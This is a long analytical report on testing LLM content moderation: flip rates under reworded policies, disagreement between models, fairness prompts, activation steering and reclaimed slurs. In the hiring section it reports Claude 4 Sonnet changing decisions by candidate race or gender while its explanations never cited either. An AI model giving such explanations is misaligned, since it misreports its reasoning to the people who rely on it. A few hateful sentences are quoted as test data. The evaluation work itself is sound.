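In 153 of 735 comparisons, Gemini's answer under the rewritten policy was in an unreadable format. Counting those as flips would raise its excess from 7.6% to 26.6%. A platform has to decide in advance what happens to a post when the model's answer is unreadable.

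A model's sensitivity to rewording depends on the policy. Under a second policy with a different structure, GPT-5.4-mini went from the least sensitive of the small models to the most sensitive, with an excess of 6.1%, while Haiku's excess fell to 0.5%. An operator therefore learns little from a published ranking and has to test its own policy.

### Real changes and clear cases

Weng and colleagues also wrote a strict and a lenient version of the policy. Both cover the same six kinds of harm, but the strict version tells the model to answer "unsafe" when in doubt, and the lenient version tells it to lean towards "safe". Switching from strict to lenient changed 32% of verdicts for Haiku, 35% for Gemini, 59% for GPT-5.6-sol, 62% for GPT-5.4-mini and 71% for DeepSeek. Of the 516 changes, 515 were towards "safe", as expected.

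In every model the researchers tested, the real change altered at least three times as many verdicts as any rewording that kept the policy's meaning. Their conclusion that models react to real and cosmetic changes "with comparable strength" and cannot tell them apart is therefore too harsh.

The size of the change is more worrying. The switch changed the small models' verdicts on 30% to 68% of the records that had the same human label under both a strict and a lenient standard. The comparison is loose because the human labellers used different standards from the models, but it suggests that a short instruction about what to do "when in doubt" can outweigh much of the detail in a policy.

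Equivalent rewrites flipped decisions on clear cases as well as on borderline ones, where either decision is acceptable. Clear cases accounted for 18% to 43% of all flips, but that range is hard to interpret because it includes jitter and depends on how many clear cases each model saw. The excess flip rate on clear cases alone is more informative. It was 2.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3% for Haiku, 3.7% for DeepSeek and 6.5% for Gemini. For the first three models, the rates on ambiguous cases were about the same, at 3.3% to 4.0%.

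A combined measure, the Policy Invariance Score, runs from 0 to 1:

PIS = max(0, 1 − 5 × [0.4E + 0.3(1 − R) + 0.3U]).

*E* is the excess flip rate, with negative values set to zero. *R* is the share of strict-to-lenient changes in the expected direction, and *U* is the share of all flips that were on clear cases under equivalent rewrites. GPT-5.4-mini scores 0.70 and DeepSeek 0.28. GPT-5.6-sol had no excess flips but scores only 0.54 because its *U* was 31%. The separate figures are more useful than the combined score because *U* is a share of flips, so a model that flipped half as often with the same mix of cases would barely improve its score.

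### Evidence from posts and hate speech

No published study seems to have run this test on social media posts and corrected for jitter. The policy styles that Palla and colleagues compared may have differed in meaning.

Li and colleagues shuffled the rules in a policy-based safety dataset and checked whether each verdict stayed the same. It did in 66% of cases for GuardReasoner-3B, 80% for Qwen3-4B, 87% for DynaGuard-8B and 89% for the version of Qwen3-4B that reasons before answering. Without knowing how often verdicts change when the same prompt is rerun, we can't tell how many would have changed without the shuffling.

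Two studies of hate speech used older models. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) ran each prompt three times on three datasets. The answers were mostly consistent, but generally less consistent when the definition contained exceptions, which fits the results on agents. In *Leveraging the Potential of Prompt Engineering for Hate Speech Detection* (2025), reversing the order of the prompt's definitions of hateful and non-hateful speech improved Llama 2's F1 by about 3% on average. This average can result from many individual changes in both directions.

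Rewording the policy very likely affects decisions on posts too, but the size of the effect in current models is unknown. Posts are shorter than records of agents' actions, so there is less to misread, but their meaning depends more on tone and slang.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

The choice of model can be as arbitrary as the choice of wording. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained the same toxicity classifier 40 times, changing only the random seed, which sets some of the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as the public original. Across their experiments, roughly 30% of texts got conflicting decisions from at least two versions.

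That figure is a worst case, because a text counts as arbitrary even if 34 versions give the same decision and only one differs. Two versions picked at random would disagree on such a text only 6% of the time. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) similarly concludes that many models for predicting reoffending can be equally good, but that the choice among them affects few people if their predictions largely overlap.

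Gomez and colleagues compare these decisions to those of a judge who flips a coin. They consider such a decision unjust even when it is correct, because it does not follow from a rule. The user also can't discover the problem, because it shows up only when someone compares several models. The coin-flip analogy slightly overstates the arbitrariness of trained classifiers, since a platform's chosen classifier always gives the same text the same answer. It fits a prompted model with 7% jitter better.

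The versions also disagreed more often on texts about race (38%) than on misogynistic or misandrist texts (20%). The researchers call this difference discriminatory, though the texts about race may have been harder to classify. Even so, the people those texts attack would get less predictable protection.

Differences between separately developed systems can be larger. Fasching and Lelkes gave seven systems the same hateful sentences about 125 groups, without a policy or definition. The average score ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. For sentences about "woke people", it ranged from 0.42 to 0.94. The systems use different scales, so their decisions would differ less if each operator set a suitable threshold.

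Models still disagree when they are given the same policy. In the study of agents, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini gave the same verdict on only 63% of records, and Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 disagreed about the Bluesky post on punching Nazis.

### How to run the test

1. Collect about 500 posts. Include clear cases, borderline cases, posts that depend on an exception and posts about each group of interest. With 5% jitter, Weng and colleagues calculate that about 185 items are enough to detect an excess of five points, and about 480 to detect three. Comparing groups takes more.
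2. Write at least three equivalent rewrites: one with different grammar, one with synonyms and one with the exceptions first. Add a version with the rules in a different order, unless the policy says that order matters. Have three people check each rewrite against the six points above.
3. Run the original prompt three times on every post. Going from three runs to six changed the jitter estimates by at most 0.4 points and the pooled excess by at most 0.8, so six are worth the cost mainly for identifying individual unstable posts.
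4. Run each rewrite and compare its answers with each original run, not with their majority. Average the disagreements and subtract the jitter rate.
5. Report observed flips, jitter and excess flips with a margin of error, for each rewrite and each group. Also report how many flips were towards removal, how many answers were unreadable, and the model version and date.
6. Run a policy flip test on the same model, to make sure that it isn't stable merely because it ignores the policy.

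Running 500 posts three times with the original policy and once with each of three rewrites takes 3,000 decisions. This costs about $30 at the roughly one cent a post that Majumdar and colleagues paid for Gemini 3.5. If one rewrite changes many decisions, the affected posts will usually show which clause needs work, much as mismatches do in binocular labelling.

### What to retest when the model changes

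Any of these results can change with a new model version, as the drop in GPT-3.5's recall on Reddit comments shows. Providers also update models without announcing it. When Weng and colleagues repeated their test later, Gemini's jitter had risen from 1.1% to 4.8% and its excess flips had fallen from 7.6% to 3.2%. They note that the models may have changed between the two tests.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, measures the change between versions *t* and *t* + 1 as

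D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)],

where g_t(x) is the outcome that version *t* gives for input *x*. It recommends testing every update on a fixed set of cases and on a fresh set. The fixed set makes versions comparable, and the fresh set can reveal problems with new kinds of content. A high D is not necessarily bad, since the new version may be correcting old mistakes, so people need to read the posts whose outcomes changed. D also includes jitter, which a tester should measure for both versions.

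After a model update, a team should rerun the whole test set, including the identity swaps, the policy flips and the comparison of error rates by group, because retesting only the posts that seem most at risk could miss others that got worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for signs that an item would get worse after an update, using tests that included programming problems, and found none that worked everywhere. The team also needs to choose the threshold τ again, because the new version may produce different probabilities.

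*AI Assurance* (2026) warns that changing the model and the prompt together is the riskiest kind of update. If a team runs the new model with the old policy before editing the policy, it can tell which change caused a problem.

Output format needs a separate check. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual comparison of Claude versions, some versions returned empty data or added explanations to answers meant to contain only code. One task passed every test one day and failed one test the next, which the researchers took as a sign of an unannounced update. Random variation between runs could explain the change just as well, and repeated runs on the first day would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

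### Whether voting across rewordings helps

An operator can also make decisions more stable by running several wordings of the policy on each post and taking the majority decision. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (Liu, 2026), two small models sorted 500 questions by the type of answer they called for, using 20 prompts with the same meaning. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 55% to 81% depending on the prompt. Agreement rates between majority votes over ten prompts varied less than those between single prompts, with a standard deviation 90% lower. Average accuracy rose by about 9%. The task was not moderation, and running ten prompts costs ten times as much as running one.

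Voting works best when the voters make different mistakes. If three models each flip on 5% of posts independently, their majority flips on only about 0.7%. Flips are unlikely to be independent when one model is given several wordings. Separate models may come closer, since Weng and colleagues found that different models mostly flipped on different records. They leave voting across equivalent policies for future work, but *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) found that voting made language models more robust as judges.

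A vote can't correct a mistake that the model makes under every wording. If Hy4 permits "Women are just so sickening" under all ten wordings, the vote will be unanimous and wrong. Higher stability therefore doesn't show that the gaps between groups are smaller, and a team that adopts voting has to measure those gaps again.

Voting on every post is probably too expensive for most platforms. They could save money by running the extra wordings only on posts where a mistake would be serious, and sending split votes to a person. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes something similar for the European Union's AI law, which is to tell the organisations that use a system how much comparable models disagree about each case, so that they can judge whether to rely on the system's output.

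## Telling the model to ignore identity or treat groups equally

If a team's tests show that a model treats groups differently, the team can add a sentence to the prompt telling it not to. Few researchers have tested such instructions on moderation decisions, and most of the evidence comes from hiring and advice.

### Four kinds of fairness instruction

The samples below are illustrations for a forum that bans attacks on protected groups.

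| Kind | Sample | How it might work |
|---|---|---|
| General appeal | "Be fair and unbiased." | The model favours answers that its training associated with fairness |
| Order to disregard attributes | "Ignore the writer's race, sex, religion and nationality." | The model gives less weight to names, profile details and dialect |
| Stepwise procedure | "Describe what the post does to its target, writing 'group X' for the group. Then check whether group X is protected. Then apply the rule." | The model commits itself to a description without the group's name, and its answer builds on that description |
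| Demand for equal scores | "These posts differ only in the group named. Keep their scores within 0.02 of each other." | The prompt fixes the relation between the answers directly |

A general instruction to be fair works only if the model can recognize its own bias, and small models seem to be bad at this. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, asked Qwen3-4B whether each of its own 4,000 decisions on comments mentioning race had relied on bias or stereotypes. It flagged 86, but these were on average less sensitive to race than the decisions it cleared. When the researchers swapped the racial group, the model's probabilities moved by an average of 0.07 percentage points on the flagged comments and 2.6 points on the others. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, did somewhat better at judging the same decisions.

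Telling a model to ignore identity can conflict with the policy. The sample policy forbids "Immigrants are vermin" but allows "Dentists are vermin", and a model that disregarded the target group could not distinguish the two. Ignoring the writer's identity makes more sense, although exceptions for reclaimed slurs can depend on it.

A stepwise procedure fails if the model gets the description wrong. When Wang and Song added a definition of hate speech that listed sex, Hy4's explanations still described hate against women as personal or individual in 20 of its 27 remaining misses, and DeepSeek's did so in 8 of 9. One DeepSeek explanation was that a threat to murder "that woman" did not target her as a member of a protected group. Under that description, the model is already treating groups alike, so telling it to be fair may change nothing. The "group X" step in the table is meant to prevent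 this error, but nobody seems to have tested it.

### A direct test on hate speech

Wang and colleagues also measured how a fairness instruction affects Qwen3-4B's decisions on Civil Comments, a public set of online comments. The prompt contained a definition of hate speech, and the model answered without reasoning first. Each cell shows the result without the instruction and then with it, in percentage points.

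| Measure | Race | Gender | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in false positive rates | 7.1 → 4.3 | 1.4 → 0.4 | 21.1 → 4.7 |
| Gap in false negative rates | 13.3 → 11.1 | 3.7 → 5.2 | 5.2 → 5.1 |
| Gap in accuracy | 0.6 → 0.6 | 0.0 → 1.4 | 17.4 → 19.3 |
| Average change in probability after an identity swap | 2.6 → 2.0 | 2.4 → 1.8 | 3.3 → 1.7 |
| Overall accuracy | 69.6 → 70.4 | 79.8 → 79.8 | 77.5 → 80.5 |

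(For race and gender, the gap is the difference between two groups. For religion, it is the sum of three groups' distances from their average, so the religion column is not comparable with the others.)

These results are fairly encouraging. The instruction reduced the gap in wrongful flags for all three attributes and made the model less sensitive to identity swaps, without lowering accuracy. It did much less to narrow the gaps in missed hate, and the gap between missed attacks on men and missed attacks on women grew.

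Part of the improvement may have come from flagging fewer comments overall. If a model wrongly flags 10% of one group's permitted comments and 20% of another's, and then flags half as many of each, the rates fall to 5% and 10%. The gap halves, but the second group's comments are still wrongly flagged at twice the rate of the first's. A team should look at the rates as well as the gap between them.

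Two other prompts did worse. Adding labelled examples made the model more sensitive to identity swaps for race, gender and religion. A prompt called "fairness imagination" narrowed the gap in wrongful flags for race and religion but widened it for gender. Wang and colleagues conclude that no method reduced bias on every measure. The race results come from 2,000 comments per group, so changes of a point or two could easily be due to chance.

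### How FairToT decides when to step in

*When to Invoke* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduces FairToT, a more elaborate method that requires nearly equal scores only when it detects a problem. The method is designed for implicit hate speech, which expresses hatred indirectly.

FairToT first replaces the group in a sentence with an empty slot and asks the model how likely the result is to be hateful. It then fills the slot with each of K groups and asks again. Let p_n0 be the score for sentence *n* with the slot empty and p_nk the score with group *k*. The difference is

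σ_nk = p_nk − p_n0.

FairToT calculates two variances from these differences:

θ_n = Var over groups of σ_nk

θ_k = Var over sentences of σ_nk.

Because p_n0 is the same for every group, θ_n is simply the variance of the groups' scores for one sentence. θ_k measures how much the model's reaction to one group varies from sentence to sentence, and θ_E is the average of θ_k over all groups. The two are combined into a risk score:

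R_n = 0.5 × min(θ_n, 0.25)/0.25 + 0.5 × θ_E.

If R_n is at least 0.35, FairToT sends the model a second prompt that shows all the versions together. The prompt has three stages:

1. Check that the versions differ only in the group.
2. Judge how harmful the message is without regard to the group.
3. Give each version a probability, with no more than 0.02 between the highest and lowest.

The prompt also tells the model to adjust the scores by −0.01, 0 and +0.01 in a repeating pattern, so that they are not identical.

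The cap in the formula's first term never has any effect, because the variance of numbers between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.25. θ_E also doesn't really measure unequal treatment. A model could give every group the same score and still have a high θ_E if that score differed from the empty-slot score by varying amounts.

### A worked example that would not trigger the correction

Ren and colleagues illustrate the method with a sentence that scored 0.88 for Black people, 0.69 for white people and 0.82 for immigrants. After correction, the scores were 0.72, 0.71 and 0.73.

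The mean of the original scores is 0.797, so their variance is

θ_n = (0.083² + 0.107² + 0.023²)/3 ≈ 0.0063.

Dividing by 0.25 gives 0.025, and the risk score is

R_n ≈ 0.013 + 0.5 × θ_E.

For the risk score to reach 0.35, θ_E would have to be about 0.67. The highest θ_E in the main results before correction is 0.24, which gives a risk score of 0.13. By the published formula, FairToT would not have intervened on this sentence.

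The paper's appendix works through five other sentences and flags them all, but it calculates θ_E differently and gets 0.86. Half of that is 0.43, which already exceeds the 0.35 trigger, so this version would flag every sentence, even one that scored the same for every group. With the main formula, θ_E for these five sentences is about 0.10 and only one of them reaches the trigger. FairToT's main selling point is deciding when to intervene, but neither version does this reliably, since the main formula also misses large gaps.

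### What equal scores show

The table gives the results for two older models. Each range covers seven configurations, which pair the language model with different hate speech classifiers.

| Model and dataset | θ_n before | θ_n after | θ_E before | θ_E after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Latent Hatred | 0.112–0.120 | 0.00007–0.00011 | 0.142–0.165 | 0.015–0.035 |
| GPT-3.5, Offensive Slang | 0.079–0.119 | 0.00007 | 0.125–0.235 | 0.004–0.024 |
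| GPT-3.5, ToxiGen | 0.028–0.049 | 0.00007 | 0.140–0.239 | 0.014–0.038 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Latent Hatred | 0.059–0.112 | 0.00007–0.00008 | 0.078–0.134 | 0.017–0.032 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Offensive Slang | 0.010–0.040 | 0.00007–0.00018 | 0.022–0.138 | 0.028–0.036 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ToxiGen | 0.031–0.064 | 0.00006–0.00008 | 0.104–0.179 | 0.016–0.083 |

The variance within sentences almost disappears, but this was practically guaranteed once the models followed the prompt's instruction to write nearly equal numbers. For four groups, the prompt prescribes adjustments of −0.01, 0, +0.01 and −0.01, which have a variance of 0.000069. This is the same as the "after" value in the appendix and close to most of those in the table.

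This does not show that models judge a single post more fairly. On a forum, the model's bias matters when it sees one post about one group on its own. A better test would put each version of the post in a separate prompt, add the fairness instruction to each and compare the scores.

The θ_E results are also inconsistent. In the main results, θ_E for GPT-3.5 on ToxiGen falls to between 0.014 and 0.038. In a later comparison of FairToT's components, the full method has a θ_E of 0.187 on the same dataset, about as high as before correction.

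Ren and colleagues used only hateful sentences and did not measure accuracy, so a model that gave every sentence a score of 0.10 would look perfectly fair but catch nothing. In the worked example, a forum that flags posts scoring 0.80 or more would catch the attacks on Black people and immigrants using the original scores, but would miss all three attacks using the corrected scores. At a threshold of 0.70, the correction helps because the forum would also catch the attack on white people. A team that equalises scores needs to choose its threshold again and check how much hate it still catches.

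Equal scores are also wrong when swapping the identity term changes the meaning, as with "black power" and "white power". One of the test sentences, "come together white people or perish", becomes a different slogan when "Muslims" replaces "white people". FairToT checks that the wording matches, but this check can't catch a change in meaning.

### Anti-bias prompts in hiring

The most thorough study of fairness instructions, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025), is about hiring. Karvonen and Marks gave models the same résumés under different names and pronouns and asked whether to interview the candidate. Earlier studies had found that a simple anti-bias prompt almost eliminated racial and gender gaps in tasks like this. Karvonen and Marks tested whether that was still true with a prompt more like one an employer would use.

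They wrote or borrowed four instructions:

- a reminder that discrimination is illegal
- an emphatic warning not to favour or disfavour any group, because of the legal consequences
- an order to double-check the assessment for hidden assumptions
- a three-paragraph statement of fairness principles

They ran each instruction separately and averaged the results. In the simple version of the task, the gap in interview rates was under two percentage points for all four open models.

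The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. The gaps came back, even though the anti-bias instructions were still in the prompt. With details from Meta, Mistral Small's racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The largest average gap in the study was 12 points, and it reached 15 with some individual instructions.

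Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white candidates and women over men. The gaps were about as large after Karvonen and Marks deleted the language about diversity that came from Meta's careers page, a possible cause of the gaps.

The racial gap in the three commercial models disappeared when the prompt asked for a short explanation before the answer, but returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Either change would have been hard to predict.

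The explanations gave no sign of bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés depending on the candidate's apparent race or gender, but never mentioned either as a reason. It recommended interviewing "Tamika Williams", saying her government experience was transferable, but rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly on the grounds that his experience was mostly in government and the military.

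The gaps appeared even though every prompt included an anti-bias instruction. Because the study had no prompts without one for comparison, it does not show whether the instructions narrowed the gaps or widened them by causing the models to overcorrect.

### Editing race and gender out of the activations

Karvonen and Marks also tried activation steering on the four open models. As a model reads, each of its layers represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A concept such as gender often corresponds to a direction among these numbers, so that texts about men and texts about women sit at different average positions along it. The edit moves every text to the midpoint:

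1. Run the model on synthetic texts about two groups and record the average activations at each layer, r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract r₋ from r₊, divide each number by its standard deviation and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction *u*.
3. Find the midpoint between the groups, b = ½(⟨r₊, u⟩ + ⟨r₋, u⟩), where ⟨r, u⟩ is the position of *r* along *u*.
4. When the model reads a real résumé, replace each activation *v* with

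v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u.

If texts about white candidates average 3 along the race direction and texts about Black candidates average 1, the edit moves every text to the midpoint, 2. Karvonen and Marks applied this edit for race and gender together, at every layer and for every token.

The edit worked much better than the instructions alone. It usually brought the gaps below one percentage point, and always below 2.5, even though the directions came from synthetic texts and the tests used real résumés. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership in the alumni group of a university such as Georgetown or Howard, which is historically Black. Removing names from the résumés would not have removed that clue.

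The edit had side effects. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. In the realistic setting, Gemma-3 12B's overall acceptance rate rose from 54% to 67%, while Mistral Small's fell from 40% to 33%. Karvonen and Marks attribute these changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't explain all of Gemma's increase. Even if one group had been 12 points behind and the edit had closed the gap by raising that group's rate, the overall rate would have risen by only six points. The edit apparently made the model generally more lenient. A moderation team that used it would have to check whether it changed the total number of flags.

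The technique requires access to the model's internal states, so an operator that uses a commercial model through an ordinary API cannot apply it. It is also riskier in moderation than in hiring. There is no good reason to use race in a hiring decision, but a moderation decision may depend on which group a post attacks or whether the writer belongs to it. Karvonen and Marks compared only Black candidates with white candidates and men with women, so the effect on other groups is unknown.

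### A one-sentence instruction on newer models

Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026), in *RupeeBias*, tested a general appeal for fairness on nine more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. They asked what starting salary a computer science graduate in India should expect. The prompts were identical except for a phrase giving the person's caste, religion, region, gender, disability or type of home town. They then added the sentence "Please ensure your response is fair and unbiased."

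For two salaries S_a and S_b that differ only in the identity given, the gap is

Δ% = 100 × |S_a − S_b| / ((S_a + S_b)/2).

With English prompts, the instruction reduced the average gap in seven of the nine models. It made almost no difference to DeepSeek V3.2 and increased the gap in GLM 5.1. With prompts in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, it reduced the gap in eight models and again increased it in GLM 5.1. Sarvam 105B, an Indian model, improved the most in English, but its gap was still very large, falling from 46.8% to 34.9%.

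Some of these improvements may have little to do with fairness. Δ% does not account for which group gets the higher salary, so random variation between answers counts as bias. Across Nair and colleagues' wider set of tasks, Sarvam's rankings of groups under different phrasings of the same question were almost unrelated. Much of its gap is therefore probably noise, and the instruction may have done more to reduce that noise than to make its answers fairer.

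### Whether the explanations become more equal

A platform that shows users the model's reasons also needs those reasons to be equally good for everyone. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) studied this for decisions in hiring, medicine, credit and law. Each prompt stated the decision and asked the model only to justify it. The two prompts in each pair differed only in the person's demographic details.

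Veldanda tried two instructions on the models with the largest differences, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 120B. One told the model to ignore personal characteristics, and the other told it to give everyone equally detailed and respectful explanations. Neither significantly reduced the differences in length, tone, hedging or reading level. When Qwen3 was told to ignore personal characteristics, its average difference in length rose from 74 words to 101, though this could be chance. Both instructions slightly reduced the difference in the number of reasons that GPT-OSS 120B gave.

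One other measure improved by 78% to 95%. It compares how much the explanations for each person change when the model has to defend the opposite decision. Veldanda points out that this result is ambiguous because the explanations may have become equally specific or equally generic.

Like Δ%, these measures use absolute differences and include random variation. Two explanations with different wording will usually differ in length even if the model has no bias. The original figures may therefore overstate how much bias there was for the instructions to remove.

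### How far the evidence applies to moderation

The hiring results are most useful as a reason to test instructions on realistic moderation prompts. A moderation prompt may contain a long policy, a username, a country and several recent posts, so it resembles the realistic hiring prompts more than the simple ones. An instruction that works on short test sentences could fail when those details are present.

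The size and direction of the hiring gaps probably don't carry over to content moderation. Hiring decisions depend on a broad judgment of merit, which leaves a lot of room for bias, while many posts clearly do or don't break a rule. The hiring models also favoured women, whereas Hy4 and DeepSeek gave women less protection from hate speech.

The only direct evidence that a fairness instruction improves moderation decisions comes from Wang and colleagues, who used small models from 2025 and earlier. Wang and Song tested 2026 models but added a definition, not a fairness instruction. No published study seems to have tested how a fairness instruction affects a 2026 model's moderation decisions. GLM 5.1's results on salaries are a reason not to assume that such an instruction would be harmless.

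A team can fill this gap for its own system with a fairly small experiment. It runs the same labelled posts under three prompts: the policy alone, the policy with the fairness instruction, and, as a control, the policy with an irrelevant sentence of about the same length. The control serves the same purpose as the paraphrase in an identity swap test. Each post goes in its own prompt, with the profile details and surrounding text that the live system would include. The team compares wrongful flags and missed violations for each group, and keeps the instruction only if it reduces the differences between groups without letting through more attacks on anyone.

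## Telling the model who is speaking or whose view to take

Telling a model to ignore the writer's identity may stop it from favouring some writers over others, but some decisions depend on who the writer is. An operator who knows who wrote a post can instead state the writer's identity in the prompt. The operator can also give the model a persona, a description of someone whose point of view it should adopt, but must then decide whose judgment should count.

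### Decisions that need context

The two "Look at these queers" captions need different decisions because different people wrote them. Several other kinds of speech also look abusive when a model is given only the words, but the missing fact is not always who wrote them.

| Kind of speech | What the decision depends on | Where a platform might find it |
|---|---|---|
| Quoting abuse to report or criticise it | Whether the words are the writer's own | Usually in the post |
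| Counter-speech, which answers an attack | What the post is replying to | Earlier posts in the conversation |
| Dialect | What the words mean in that dialect | Knowledge of the dialect |
| Friendly insults | How the writer and the reader know each other | Their earlier exchanges, if anywhere |
| Reclaimed slurs | Whether the writer belongs to the group, and the tone | Sometimes the post or profile, often nowhere |

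A model needs to know the dialect, but not that the writer is Black, to understand that "his ass" can simply mean "him". Friendly insults are harder to interpret. Sabadin and colleagues summarise research that calls these insults "mock impoliteness" and describes them as a way of coping with hostility, though a filter that ignores context mistakes them for hostility. For most cases in the table, an operator would do better to supply the conversation and a clear rule on quotation than anyone's identity.

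Reclaimed slurs are the exception, but even there the author's group membership isn't enough to decide whether a post is hate speech. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word (the slur for gay men) and the b-word. Six to nine members of the community that the slur targets annotated each set. They said whether they would want a moderation model to report each post as hate speech, once assuming the author belonged to the group and once assuming the author didn't.

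The annotators often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for more than two judges, was between 0.17 and 0.20 for posts by supposed members and between −0.06 and 0.25 for posts by supposed outsiders. Some of the disagreement came from differences in what the annotators knew. One post said that women, whom it called by the b-word, "want a lemonade moment so bad". One annotator read this as a reference to Beyoncé, and another thought it was nonsense.

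Annotators were generally less willing to report a post containing the n-word or the f-word if they supposed that the author belonged to the group the slur targets. Perspective scores only the text, and its scores were closer to the annotators' answers for outsiders. On n-word posts, the average gap between its score and the share of annotators who wanted the post reported was 0.14 if the author was an outsider and 0.42 if the author was Black.

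### What a platform can know about the speaker

Most posts don't include information about who wrote them, so the author's profile is the obvious place to look. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 19 teams built systems to detect reclaimed LGBTQ-related words. For Italian and Spanish posts, teams could enter one system that used only the post and another that also used the author's bio.

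Adding the bios lowered macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for reclaimed and other uses, in 15 of 24 comparisons. The biggest gain was about 0.03 and the biggest loss was 0.15. Teams blamed uninformative bios, such as "Music lover" or "Madrid".

Most of these systems were small fine-tuned models, which may handle irrelevant text worse than current general-purpose models. But when one team prompted Claude Haiku 4.5, including the bio changed its score by only about 0.01, up in Italian and down in Spanish.

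A platform could go further and infer a user's identity. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, had a language model estimate from each tweet and bio how likely the user was to be LGBTQ, then trained a second model on those estimates. In Italian, their better run scored 0.856, below the 0.898 of the organisers' baseline, which joined the bio to the post. In Spanish, the two scored almost the same.

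That is a small benefit for the privacy risk. A platform using such a system would estimate its users' sexual orientation, and the estimates could expose people if they leaked or if a hostile government demanded them. Tedeschini and Fasulo say they do not endorse using their system to identify or expose anyone as LGBTQ, but a platform probably could not deploy it without making that inference.

Asking users to declare their identity avoids the guesswork, but the platform can't easily check the answer, so someone who wants to use slurs can claim to belong to the group. People who have not come out would also have to do so, at least to the platform, to benefit from the exception. Dialect is no substitute, because, as *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) points out, not all Black people use African American English and not everyone who uses it is Black.

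### Eight models, three slurs and two prompts

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) used the same 300 posts to test whether models can tell reclaimed slurs from derogatory ones. It tested four general-purpose models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and WildChat, a small model based on Llama. It also tested four moderation systems: OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard. Perspective was a baseline.

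The correct answer for each post was the majority view of the community annotators, who were asked whether the slur was reclaimed if the author belonged to the group. By that standard, about 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses.

In the first prompt, Chance and Chang asked whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory, what context it appeared in, and why. The second prompt added definitions of both labels and of eight contexts, such as quotation and counter-speech, and an instruction to assume that the author belonged to the group. ShieldGemma works from a written policy, so for the second version they added a sentence to its policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. They ran Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard only once because those models' output format did not allow the second prompt.

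Agreement with the annotators was low, with kappa ranging from −0.10 to 0.30 over all three slurs. It was highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word, where almost every model scored below zero and the best, Llama 3, reached 0.04.

Labeling every slur as reclaimed would have been correct 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation were more accurate, and only with the second prompt. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post.

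In Chance and Chang's tests, general-purpose models did not consistently do better than models trained for moderation. GPT-4o did slightly better than Omni-Moderation, but ShieldGemma beat Gemma 2, the model it is built on, and Llama 3 and Llama Guard 3 were nearly tied. Chance and Chang had expected the general-purpose models to do better, on the theory that safety training removes nuance.

### What the definitions changed

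The second prompt raised F1 for reclaimed uses by 0.11 to 0.27 in GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma, but lowered it in Llama 3 and WildChat. When Gemma 2 changed an answer, the new answer was right more often than not for all three slurs. Changed answers from Llama 3 and WildChat were usually wrong.

ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, which looks like a clear success for a one-sentence amendment. To see whether the model got better at telling the two uses apart, let d_R be the average change in the probability of a violation for reclaimed uses, and d_D the average change for derogatory uses. The amendment separates the two uses only if

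S = d_D − d_R

is well above zero.

| Posts | Change for reclaimed uses | Change for derogatory uses | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three slurs | −0.13 | −0.06 | 0.07 |
| N-word | −0.15 | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| B-word | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.03 |

The amendment made ShieldGemma more lenient towards both reclaimed uses and attacks. For the n-word, leniency increased almost as much for attacks on Black people as for Black users' own speech, and for the b-word it increased more for attacks. F1 still rose because most posts in the set were reclaimed uses and the model had been flagging too many of them.

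Measuring F1 on reclaimed uses also makes the result look better than it is. A system that never flagged a slur would have a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 1 on reclaimed uses, giving an F1 of 2 × 0.59 × 1 / (0.59 + 1), or about 0.74. ShieldGemma's improved score is lower than that. This F1 can rise even as the system misses more attacks, so a team that adds an exception for reclaimed slurs also needs to count the attacks it now misses.

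The definitions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. With the second prompt, explanations for all three slurs often repeated the prompt's own words, such as "camaraderie" and "pride". The word "reclamatory", which appeared only in the second prompt, became one of the most characteristic words in explanations of why a slur was derogatory. Without the definitions, the explanations more often cited something in the post, such as an emoji or an affectionate tone. An operator who read the new explanations might well think the model understood the policy better.

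Naming the context also had mixed results. Gemma 2's accuracy rose from 25% to 41%, while WildChat's fell from 28% to 5% because it began putting nearly everything into three of the eight categories.

### How much weight the audit can bear

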